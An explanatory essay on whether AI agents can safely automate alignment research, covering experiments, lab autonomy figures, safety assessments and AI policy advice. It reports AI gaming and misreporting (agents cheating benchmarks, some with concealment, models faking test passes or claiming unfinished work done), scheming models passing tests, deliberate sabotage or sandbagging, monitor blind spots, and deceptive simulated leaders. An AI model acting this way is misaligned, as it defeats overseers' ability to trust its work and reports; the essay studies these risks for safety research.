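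The agents repeated steps 2 to 4 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising. They never saw the test questions, and the rules forbade them from training the small model to imitate a stronger one. That restriction makes the experiment more relevant to the most advanced models, which have no stronger model to imitate.

### How the scoring worked

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. If the untrained model scored *b* on a benchmark and the trained model scored *s*, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the method had closed a fraction

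(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

of the gap to a perfect score. A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap.

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the *n*th root of their product for *n* benchmarks. Suppose one method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, while another closes 50% on each. The first has the higher ordinary average (63% against 50%), but the second has the higher geometric mean (50% against 43%). If a method makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, so an agent could not succeed by mastering one test and neglecting the others.

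The evaluator also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at school mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

### Whether the improvements carried over

A high score could mean only that a method suited those particular benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues held back one benchmark for each failure and never told the agents about it. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures. When the agents optimised only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over.

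The researchers also used Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI system puts a model through difficult conversations and looks for bad behaviour. In conversations of one, three and five turns, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every combination of failure type and conversation length. This is the cleanest of the tests because the researchers had not used Petri to choose anything, whereas they had chosen among the leading methods using the hidden benchmark. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had trained.

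In another experiment, agents spent a week on each of two much larger models, one with 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures together. Working on them together matters because a fix for one failure can make another worse.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

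However, the people had only one attempt and could not revise an idea after seeing its score. This was a severe handicap because neglecting a single benchmark reduced the total score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A researcher who saw such a result would normally fix the problem and try again, as the agents did. The researchers who ran the study do not treat this as a direct comparison and note that people at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

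The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If 150 methods all truly closed 30% of the gap, and scoring noise had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the best would appear to close about 38%. The hidden benchmark and the Petri conversations are good evidence that the improvements were real, but they do not remove this inflation from the agents' lead over the human ideas.

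The cost comparison is more reliable. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in language model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not including the computing for training. The researchers paid people $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours on one idea.

### Cheating

Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded 39 (2.4%) for cheating. Most of the cheating attempts were crude, but some involved concealment. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none was among the methods the researchers reported.

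The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor recognised. The true rate would be about 3% if the monitor caught 80% of cases, and about 24% if it caught only 10%. The monitor used the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots.

Cheating did little damage here because each dishonest result was one of many, and the researchers retested the leading methods on material the agents could not reach. The same arrangement would help against a misaligned agent, but less reliably. The researchers point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent with a hidden aim might also submit a method that really raised the scores but gave the trained model some other tendency that no benchmark measured.

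### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues addressed a problem more central to alignment research. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and some of their corrections would then be wrong. The researchers imitated this with a small model as the teacher and a model about eight times larger as the student. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better.

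They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it learned from correct answers. If it instead learns from the teacher's flawed answers and reaches 70%, it has recovered half the gap.

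Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97 for about $18,000. The agents had far more working time than the two people and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They also found several unintended ways to raise their scores that the researchers had not predicted.

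The agents' ideas had mixed results when the researchers applied them elsewhere. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, but a second method worked on mathematics and failed on programming. When the researchers tried another of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they implemented it poorly, but also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents started with.

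The two experiments had somewhat different results on whether people should direct the search. Wen and colleagues found that agents did much better when each began with a different, loosely described direction, because otherwise they soon converged on the same few approaches. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a specific human idea with 30 that didn't, and found no benefit from the idea. Their agents also converged, with 98% of the methods for sycophancy using the same basic technique, but scores kept rising. Perhaps variety matters less when the literature already contains a good approach to the problem.

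The researchers could score methods on the weak-teacher problem only because they already had the correct answers and had hidden them. Nobody will have such answers for work beyond human judgement, so even if a method scored perfectly, people would have to infer that it still worked there.

### A slightly weaker model training its successor

Most of these experiments used a strong model to improve much weaker ones, but a company that wants to align its next model has to use a weaker model to improve a stronger one. In a smaller study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet 5 could create training examples but not change the training method.

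In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That solution used about 2,400 examples, while comparable published methods for open models have used hundreds of thousands or more.

This result is encouraging for supervision by weaker models, but the two models differed little in capability. They scored 156 and 158 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a gap of about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate, whereas a trusted model might be a year behind. The score behind this result also came from the same kind of Petri conversations that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, so it was not an independent test.

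### What the laboratories report about autonomy

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for a lot of human help. Between January and July, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. That figure leaves out failed tasks, so the agents completed an even smaller share of all such tasks alone. For example, if they had succeeded at 60% of the tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help.

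By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

Anthropic published its own figures later that month in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figures use a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without people and identifies the problem itself.

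Anthropic classified 26% of its AI research and development as level 4, "leads", in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none of the work it measured was at level 5. The term "leads" overstates the AI's role, since a person still chooses the task. The agents in the ten-failure experiment would also fit level 4. They worked for up to two days without instructions, but people had chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules.

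*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR, an outside organization, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Staff told METR that they mainly used the models as assistants. Employees guessed that AI made them up to 12 times faster, but this is weak evidence of the company's overall speedup, because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster to the same degree.

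In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That may soon change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

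### Capability, access and checking

AI systems are already capable enough for this part of alignment research. Sonnet 5 is 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index, or roughly nine months of progress at the recent rate, so the work does not require the most capable and dangerous models.

Alignment research with measurable targets also doesn't require much access. An agent needs a model to train, a GPU and somewhere to send the result for scoring. When Chen and colleagues removed internet access from the sycophancy experiment, they detected no loss in performance. That was a single run, but it suggests that a company could confine such agents with little loss in performance if it first gave them the relevant literature.

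Training a company's next leading model is more dangerous, because the agent would influence a system that will later have far more access. The company could limit the agent to writing training examples, as in the Sonnet 5 study, and have people and ordinary software do the rest. A person who spends a minute on each example could read 2,400 in a 40-hour week, but would need 125 weeks to read 300,000. Small datasets are much easier to supervise, although a reader may not foresee what a model will learn from examples that look harmless.

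The results are easy to check against the benchmarks, but the benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally receive. They also checked general abilities in only three areas.

### Whether it would be decisive alone

Reducing common failures is valuable. For example, a model that resists prompt injection is harder for an outsider to turn against its owner. But benchmarks are worst at measuring the failures most likely to cause a catastrophe. If a model behaves dangerously once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of revealing it. A scheming model might behave well in every test, so agents that optimise test scores would have nothing to correct.

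Alignment research may also be slowed by failures that appear only after an AI has worked on a project for days. In the main experiment, each agent tried about 30 methods in two days because training and scoring were quick. If each trial took three days, the same 30 attempts would take an agent three months. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

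Companies can use the same kind of agent to make models more capable, and they currently devote far more resources to that. In a sample week in July, according to Mint, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for research that AI itself carried out. Shifting more computing power to safety would help, but only on problems the available benchmarks cover.

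AI systems that humans can still control could therefore do this part of alignment research, but it would probably not be decisive alone. It could contribute to a decisive result by giving researchers more time for problems without a score. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from inventing and testing methods to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without merely learning the test. Agents could help write those evaluations, but someone would still have to judge whether a new benchmark measured the failure people were worried about.

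## Alignment research that depends on judgement

Before a company releases a new model, someone has to judge from the test results how it will behave in use. No benchmark can settle that question, and much of alignment research depends on similar judgements. Researchers decide which experiments are worth running, whether a finding in a small model will hold in a large one, and how much several imperfect findings prove together. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that if AI agents take over this work, people could release a dangerously misaligned model while believing it is safe.

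The agents in this argument are not scheming towards a hidden aim, but they make mistakes and sometimes cut corners, as existing models do. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Bowkis and colleagues also set aside the possibility that research fails to find a way to align the next model, because people would then know that they had failed.

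### The argument premise by premise

Under this plan, copies of the current model help people study how to align the next one. If the next model seems safe enough, the company deploys it, and it helps with research on aligning its own successor. The hope is that each step is small enough for the current model to manage.

Each round has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming. The estimate must be both low and calibrated. If 100 such assessments each put the risk at 1%, about one of the 100 models should turn out to be scheming. If the next model will also do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research.

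Producing the assessment involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and where human judgement is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, few people could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether it does. Judging what a set of experiments implies about a new model is much harder, and it comes up in two forms.

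Some alignment research depends on judging whether it measured what matters. Nobody can safely give a model the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so researchers use proxies, such as honesty tests, studies of a model's internal workings, and experiments on weaker models. Someone has to judge how much each proxy reveals about the new model. Someone also has to decide how to combine the evidence when the findings may all be wrong for the same reason.

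Bowkis and colleagues use examples from the history of science to support the claim that people judge such things badly. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. This rather general evidence shows that whole fields can be wrong for decades, but not how often experts would misjudge the safety of a model. The argument, however, requires only occasional serious errors that nobody notices in time.

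Human research contains such errors too. There are five reasons why they may be harder to spot in research by AI:

- Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those people miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people would not, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
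- Copies of one model share their training and their parameters, so their errors are more alike than those of different people.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can, which makes it harder to see how the findings depend on one another and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.
- Methods for aligning a superhuman AI may rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

Later work exposes most scientific errors, but in alignment research that work could come after the model has been released. Charlie Griffin, who contributed to the paper, argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes people can safely observe and learn from. For example, a company that wants a faster model can build one and time it, but it can't safely test whether a model would seize power by giving the model the opportunity.

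The premises are plausible, but some are stronger than others. It seems hard to deny that there is no safe way to get feedback on the most dangerous kinds of failure. Reasoning that people cannot follow is a problem for later, since the argument does not show that the next one or two generations of AI systems would need it.

### Ten reassuring tests

Suppose that ten tests all suggest a model is not scheming. Each is fallible, and a scheming model would pass it 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that a scheming model would pass all ten is

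0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, perhaps a mistaken theory of how training shapes a model's aims, and that a scheming model would then pass every one. The chance that all ten mislead is at least 5%, roughly half a million times higher than before.

The effect on the final assessment depends on how likely scheming seemed beforehand. Say it was 20%, and that a model which is not scheming always passes. After ten passes, someone who treats the tests as independent would put the chance of scheming at about one in 40 million. Someone who allows for the shared assumption would put it at

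(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2%.

Ten more tests that relied on the same assumption would barely change this figure, but a single test that did not rely on it would lower it to about 0.25%, even if that test were no more accurate than the others. A large body of AI research could therefore be less informative than one good study that approaches the question differently.

Researchers could run all ten tests competently and report them honestly, and someone could still easily combine the results wrongly, because nothing in them reveals the 5%. A person has to think of the assumption and guess how likely it is to be false. Safety engineers sometimes draw networks that record how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but a network includes only the dependencies that somebody has noticed. These dependencies can also change. If a new model became able to influence its own training,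 every finding that assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

An agent could pick out the few most important studies so that people had less to combine, but they would then be trusting the agent's opinion of what is important. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a variation in which the agent designs a handful of new studies meant to capture what the whole body of research found. The new studies score higher the better a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them alone. This would give people much less to read, but it would not remove a false assumption shared by the original studies, because the new studies score well by agreeing with the original ones.

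### Starting with research that experiments can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful. His essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | See whether a measurement improved | Lowering a model's rate of flattery |
| "Normal science" | Experiments, predictions, mathematics | Finding that training on insecure code makes a model misbehave more widely |
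| "Conceptual research" | Thinking and arguing about it | Planning an overall strategy or safety case |

People have a good record of evaluating normal science but a much weaker one with conceptual questions, as the lasting disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using large amounts of it to find better ways to evaluate conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help readers catch them.

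He also points out that people rarely judge work by its content alone. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because an ordinary suspect could not have invented one so consistent. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. Researchers can usually assume that a human colleague was trying to get the right answer, but they have less reason to assume this about an AI. They can get some evidence of its intentions by studying how it was made and how it behaves elsewhere. If an AI trained on easy physics problems does equally well on harder ones that people can still check, that is some reason to trust it on problems slightly too hard for people to check.

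Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this can go far enough without a better theory of how AI systems generalise. Training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests might teach it what makes models honest, but if those tests do not measure honesty, it may instead learn what makes models pass them. Nobody can confirm that the agent's skill carries over to a task if they cannot recognise success on that task.

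Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He is "cautiously optimistic" that building a first AI researcher as good as the top human experts will need no great conceptual advance, so people could do most of the conceptual work themselves. Bowkis and colleagues think people are unreliable at it too. The disagreement matters most for the first few safety assessments. If people can make two or three sound assessments on their own, they gain better tools for the next one, but if they get the first one wrong, the agents that help with every later assessment may be misaligned.

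Carlsmith finds some comfort in commercial incentives. Companies also want AI to develop products and cure diseases, and those tasks raise similar problems of evaluation, so companies will do much of the work of solving them anyway. But he warns that this work may come too late. A company could automate its capabilities research first, and have much more powerful models before anyone has learned to evaluate their work in fuzzier fields.

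### Whether evaluating is easier than doing

The alignment researcher Jan Leike has long defended a simpler reason for optimism, that judging work is usually easier than producing it. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written when he was at OpenAI, gives examples from many fields. Most people can compare two smartphones, for instance, though very few could build one. If the same is true of alignment research, people can let AI systems produce it and spend their own time evaluating it.

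Leike's most relevant example comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours, and reviewing it takes about 12 hours in total. Yet when the conference had two committees judge the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions, which he considers remarkably high.

Kirgis, Kapoor and their co-authors cite the same experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) as evidence that peer review is unreliable, because a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Both descriptions are accurate. Together, the figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. Two committees that accepted 23% at random would agree about 65% of the time, mainly because they would both reject most papers, so 77% agreement is not much better than chance. Agreement also does not show that the committees were right, because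 they could share prejudices.

Leike acknowledges several limits. Buyers cannot easily test nutritional supplements, and the market is full of poor ones. Work designed to deceive may be far harder to evaluate than honest work. It is also unclear how much easier evaluation is than generation when people cannot try out what they are evaluating, which is the situation Griffin describes.

He adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would struggle too, because anyone who solved the problem would be unable to convince the others. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks evaluating alignment research is hopeless, but a weaker one to Bowkis and colleagues. They expect research by AIs to be harder to evaluate than research by humans, and they do not claim that human research is safe from the same errors.

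Leike later moved to Anthropic, and his essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that researchers there made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though much of the team's work in 2025 focused on them. He is nevertheless more optimistic than before. Researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment, and he expects that people will still be able to understand the work of an AI that does research at the human level, because it is in their own field. If models lack good research taste, they could try many ideas, discard the dull results, and replicate the interesting ones repeatedly.

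Having copies of one model replicate a result would catch accidental errors but not a misunderstanding that all the copies share. Leike also says that decisions requiring taste take up a very small fraction of researchers' time, but the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance. For example, signing off a safety assessment might take one afternoon. A reader who replied to the essay objected that judgement cannot be separated from the rest of the work. An agent that writes ordinary research code also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and people cannot double-check every one of these choices.

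### Debate and other forms of scalable oversight

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people evaluate work they could not evaluate well alone. Leike's 2022 essay cites an early success, in which people who read an AI's criticisms of a text found 50% more flaws than people without help. More ambitious methods divide a hard question into easier ones.

In a debate, for example, one AI defends a claim and another attacks it. If a false claim rests on a chain of deductions, at least one step must be faulty. The attacker points to that step, and a person has to judge only whether it holds. This is appealing because a person might be able to settle a long argument that nobody could check in full by answering one question.

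Bowkis and colleagues have doubts about using such methods for safety assessments. Their scepticism deserves some weight because one of them, Geoffrey Irving, was the lead author of the original 2018 debate proposal. They point out that some of the smaller questions will still require judgements on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the model a company wants to release. Dividing the problem helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research.

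They also think that existing methods have no good way to combine the answers. Each part of a safety assessment gives a probability rather than a deduction, and the conclusion depends on how the parts are related. In the example of the ten tests, a judge could correctly decide that each test misleads 20% of the time and still get an overall figure that is far too low, because the tests share an assumption. A good opponent would point out the assumption if it noticed it, but a copy of the same model might not. Even if the opponent did point it out, the judge would still have to decide whether the chance that the assumption is false is 5% or 0.5%.

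People could test these methods before relying on them. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts questions that experts can already answer, and measuring how much each method improves the non-experts' judgement. The results would be useful evidence, but even success would not show that the methods work on questions nobody can answer.

### Agents on two unpublished research questions

Much of this debate is about future AI systems, but Kirgis and colleagues tested how well models available in mid-2026 could do research without a score to improve. They gave the models the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had written for NeurIPS, so the models could not look up the answers. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer matches the kind it was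 built for.

Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of language model use, additional computing for experiments, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave one a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents did all of the engineering, reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were reasonable, and the original authors recognised several as similar to their own early approaches. The agents went wrong after their first setbacks. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours based on small experiments, and then claimed in a paper that no method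 of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their language model budget unspent.

The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents, unable to judge which ones mattered, added caveats instead of changing course.

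The findings of Kirgis and colleagues support the view that honest agents can produce misleading research. They found no significant cheating, and the agents readily gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Yet one agent still concluded far too much from six failed attempts. An agent would make the same mistake in a safety assessment if it looked for signs of deception in a new model in six ways, found none, and reported that none existed.

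The human experts caught the errors easily, which is more encouraging for supervision, but they had spent months on the same questions and already had their own answers. When an AI assesses whether a new model is scheming, nobody will have an independent answer to check its assessment against.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The study's core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the result was not limited to one model or set of tools. Stronger models have appeared since, and METR's staff rated the newest ones as borderline at designing evaluations. Models may therefore be close to being able to do this kind of research, but there is no good evidence that any of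 them can do it yet.

### Deliberate sabotage

The discussion so far has covered agents that make honest mistakes or take shortcuts. A scheming agent could introduce errors on purpose, or withhold its best work and let people believe it had nothing better. Carlsmith notes that this would also weaken the comparison with other sciences. An AI that was excellent at biology might choose to be mediocre at alignment, so its record in biology would be weak evidence of its honesty in alignment research.

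He sees three ways to proceed: scheming might not arise in the models people want to use, people might detect or prevent it, or they might get good research from models that are scheming. He finds the last option "quite scary" because it would depend almost entirely on judging the work by its content, which is what people do worst in conceptual research. A supervisor who cannot tell a good safety assessment from an honestly mistaken one has little chance of recognising one that a capable scheming model has falsified.

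### Reasons to stop and reasons to release

The tested models cannot yet do open-ended alignment research, so they have not reached its controllable range. When models can do it, confining them will help less than it does for work that a computer can score. An agent that writes research papers needs no access to critical systems, and a company could keep it offline. The danger comes from people acting on its conclusions, which confinement does not prevent. The ceiling of the controllable range therefore depends on how much a company relies on judgements it cannot check.

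A company could rely on AI systems to find flaws in a safety assessment much more safely than to confirm that it has none. If an agent finds a flaw, people can examine it, and a false alarm mainly wastes their time. Carlsmith expects evidence of danger to be one of the useful products of automated research even if the larger project fails, because it could persuade people to slow down. If the agent reports that it found no flaw, people have nothing specific to examine. A company can use AI systems at or somewhat above the present level to look for reasons not to release a model, including assumptions that its tests share, but it should not treat their failure to find any as a strong reason to release one. People are not very good at making the overall assessment either, but for now it has to remain their work.

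## Advising governments

Governments often have to act on judgements that nobody can test in advance. Suppose a minister must decide whether her country should back an agreed pause on training AI models more powerful than the best existing ones. An AI adviser could do anything from identifying the companies the pause would affect to recommending a decision. Some of this help is much easier to check than the rest.

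| Part of the advice | Question about the pause | Access the AI needs | When an error shows | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Which training runs would it stop? | Public documents, some confidential reports | Within hours, if someone looks | Any official who opens the source |
| Forecasting | Will other countries join within a year? | News and data | On the date the forecast names | Anyone who keeps score |
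| Analysing options | Would a limit on computing work better than a full halt? | Cost estimates, intelligence assessments | Years later, if ever | Other departments, outside experts |
| Drafting rules | What counts as one training run? | Existing law | When a company finds a loophole | Lawyers and engineers, beforehand |
| Designing and negotiating a treaty | What should the country offer and demand? | The government's secret negotiating limits | Days for a bad offer, years for a bad clause | Diplomats, and rivals who may keep quiet |
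| Recommending a decision | Should she back the pause? | Her attention and trust | Perhaps never | People who have formed their own view |

Little is publicly known about how much governments already use such advice. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the British forecasting startup Mantic has worked for the British government, but this does not show that any minister has changed a decision because of that work.

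### Facts and draft rules

Current models can gather most of the facts. A forecaster who works with the startup Preseen writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's AI agent read Ethiopian election results in official Amharic documents.

An official can check a stated fact by opening its source, but an omission is harder to notice. If a briefing accurately describes nine companies that oppose a pause and leaves out three that support it, checking every sentence will reveal no errors. Someone has to search separately to find the missing three.

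Models can also draft rules, and loopholes are the main danger. Suppose the draft bans any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could train a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, stop, and continue a month later with another 6 × 10²⁴ under a new project name. Lawyers and engineers can look for such tricks before the rule takes effect. A misaligned AI might leave a loophole on purpose, but drafting is still one of the safer parts to delegate because the text is short and fixed, and companies, campaigners and other governments all have reasons to examine it.

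### Forecasts

AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about the near future. In early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on 99 questions. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, which could easily have been chance. In the second quarter of 2025 their lead had been 20 points. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

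The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reached a similar conclusion in July. Superforecasters are people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark's human results come from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the Institute acknowledges the same weakness and has planned a new round.

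A forum post by Dominus (2026) raises a different problem. On questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, ForecastBench gives each entrant the current market price. By August it had tested 527 forecasters, and none had reliably beaten that price. Some of the skill that AI systems show on these questions may therefore come from the market price, and the minister may need an answer to a question that has no market price.

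Her questions are also harder than the usual ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes four kinds of forecast that AI has not yet been shown to make well, and a decision about a pause requires all four.

She wants a conditional forecast of what will happen if her country backs the pause. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there think the systems have improved but still trail the best superforecasters.

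She also needs to know what the pause would cause. Governments might back a pause because a serious AI accident has just happened. A forecaster could then correctly predict more accidents in the years after a pause than without one, even if the pause prevented some. The Institute is testing whether AI can tell causation from correlation. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

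The subject and the timescale still make the effects of a pause hard to forecast. Human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. The effects of a pause might also take decades to appear, and nobody has had time to score AI forecasts over such a period. The minister can reasonably use an AI system's forecast of next month's vote in a foreign parliament, but she has much less reason to trust the system's estimate of how far a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

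### Predicting what a policy would do

AI does better at predicting the effects of familiar kinds of policy. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the registered plans of economics studies and compared the models' predictions with results released after their training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the outcome normally varies), compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect from the other papers. The models were also fairly good at identifying which of their predictions were likely to be wrong, which would help an official decide which ones to check. But nearly all the studies were randomised trials, which can't be used to test a policy like a worldwide pause.

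The way officials word a question can change a model's answer. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 policies whose effects researchers had already measured. On the harder questions, the models had to say whether a policy had increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. They were right 72% of the time when the question was plain. When it mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, they were right 34% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

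This is close to sycophancy, though the models deferred to imaginary analysts rather than to the person asking. If the minister begins by saying that her officials all consider a pause useless, a model may repeat their opinion and add new arguments for it. One independent researcher did the study, and the models varied widely. GPT-5.2 was right on 94% of the harder questions across all the ways of asking.

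Asking the same question several times helps little. Taking the majority of ten answers raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models kept making the same mistakes. It would be more useful to have one official ask the question as a supporter of the pause and another ask it as an opponent. If they get different answers, neither answer deserves much trust.

### Treaties and bargaining

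An AI could draft treaty clauses much as it would domestic rules, though engineers would have to confirm that inspectors could verify compliance. It would need access to more confidential information to give useful advice on negotiations, such as the fact that the government is asking for a six-month pause but would accept eighteen months. A leak of that figure could ruin the country's negotiating position, so the government would need to run the model on computers it controls.

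Experiments give some reason to doubt models' judgement here. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then privately chose its real move. The options included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Deadlines also seemed to change behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 was restrained in its four games without a deadline and lost them all, but in its eight games with a deadline it escalated much further and won six.

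Newer models may behave differently, and the setting may have discouraged compromise because every game produced a winner. But treaty talks have deadlines too, and a pause requires every side to give something up. Payne's models also did what they had announced only about 70% of the time. Bluffing is useful against a rival government, but the minister would not want her adviser to deceive her.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise states on nuclear policy. In the arms-control scenarios, GLM advised against cooperating in 72% of its answers and ERNIE, also a Chinese model, in 41%. The researchers asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 65% of the arms-control questions. A minister who asks one model once may therefore not realize that asking again, or asking another model,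 could produce different advice. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it measures the models' tendencies and not the quality of their advice.

The wording mattered here too. Most of the arms-control questions offered only two answers, to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they did, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The minister would probably learn more by asking on what terms to back a pause than whether to back one.

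### The adviser's influence on its supervisor

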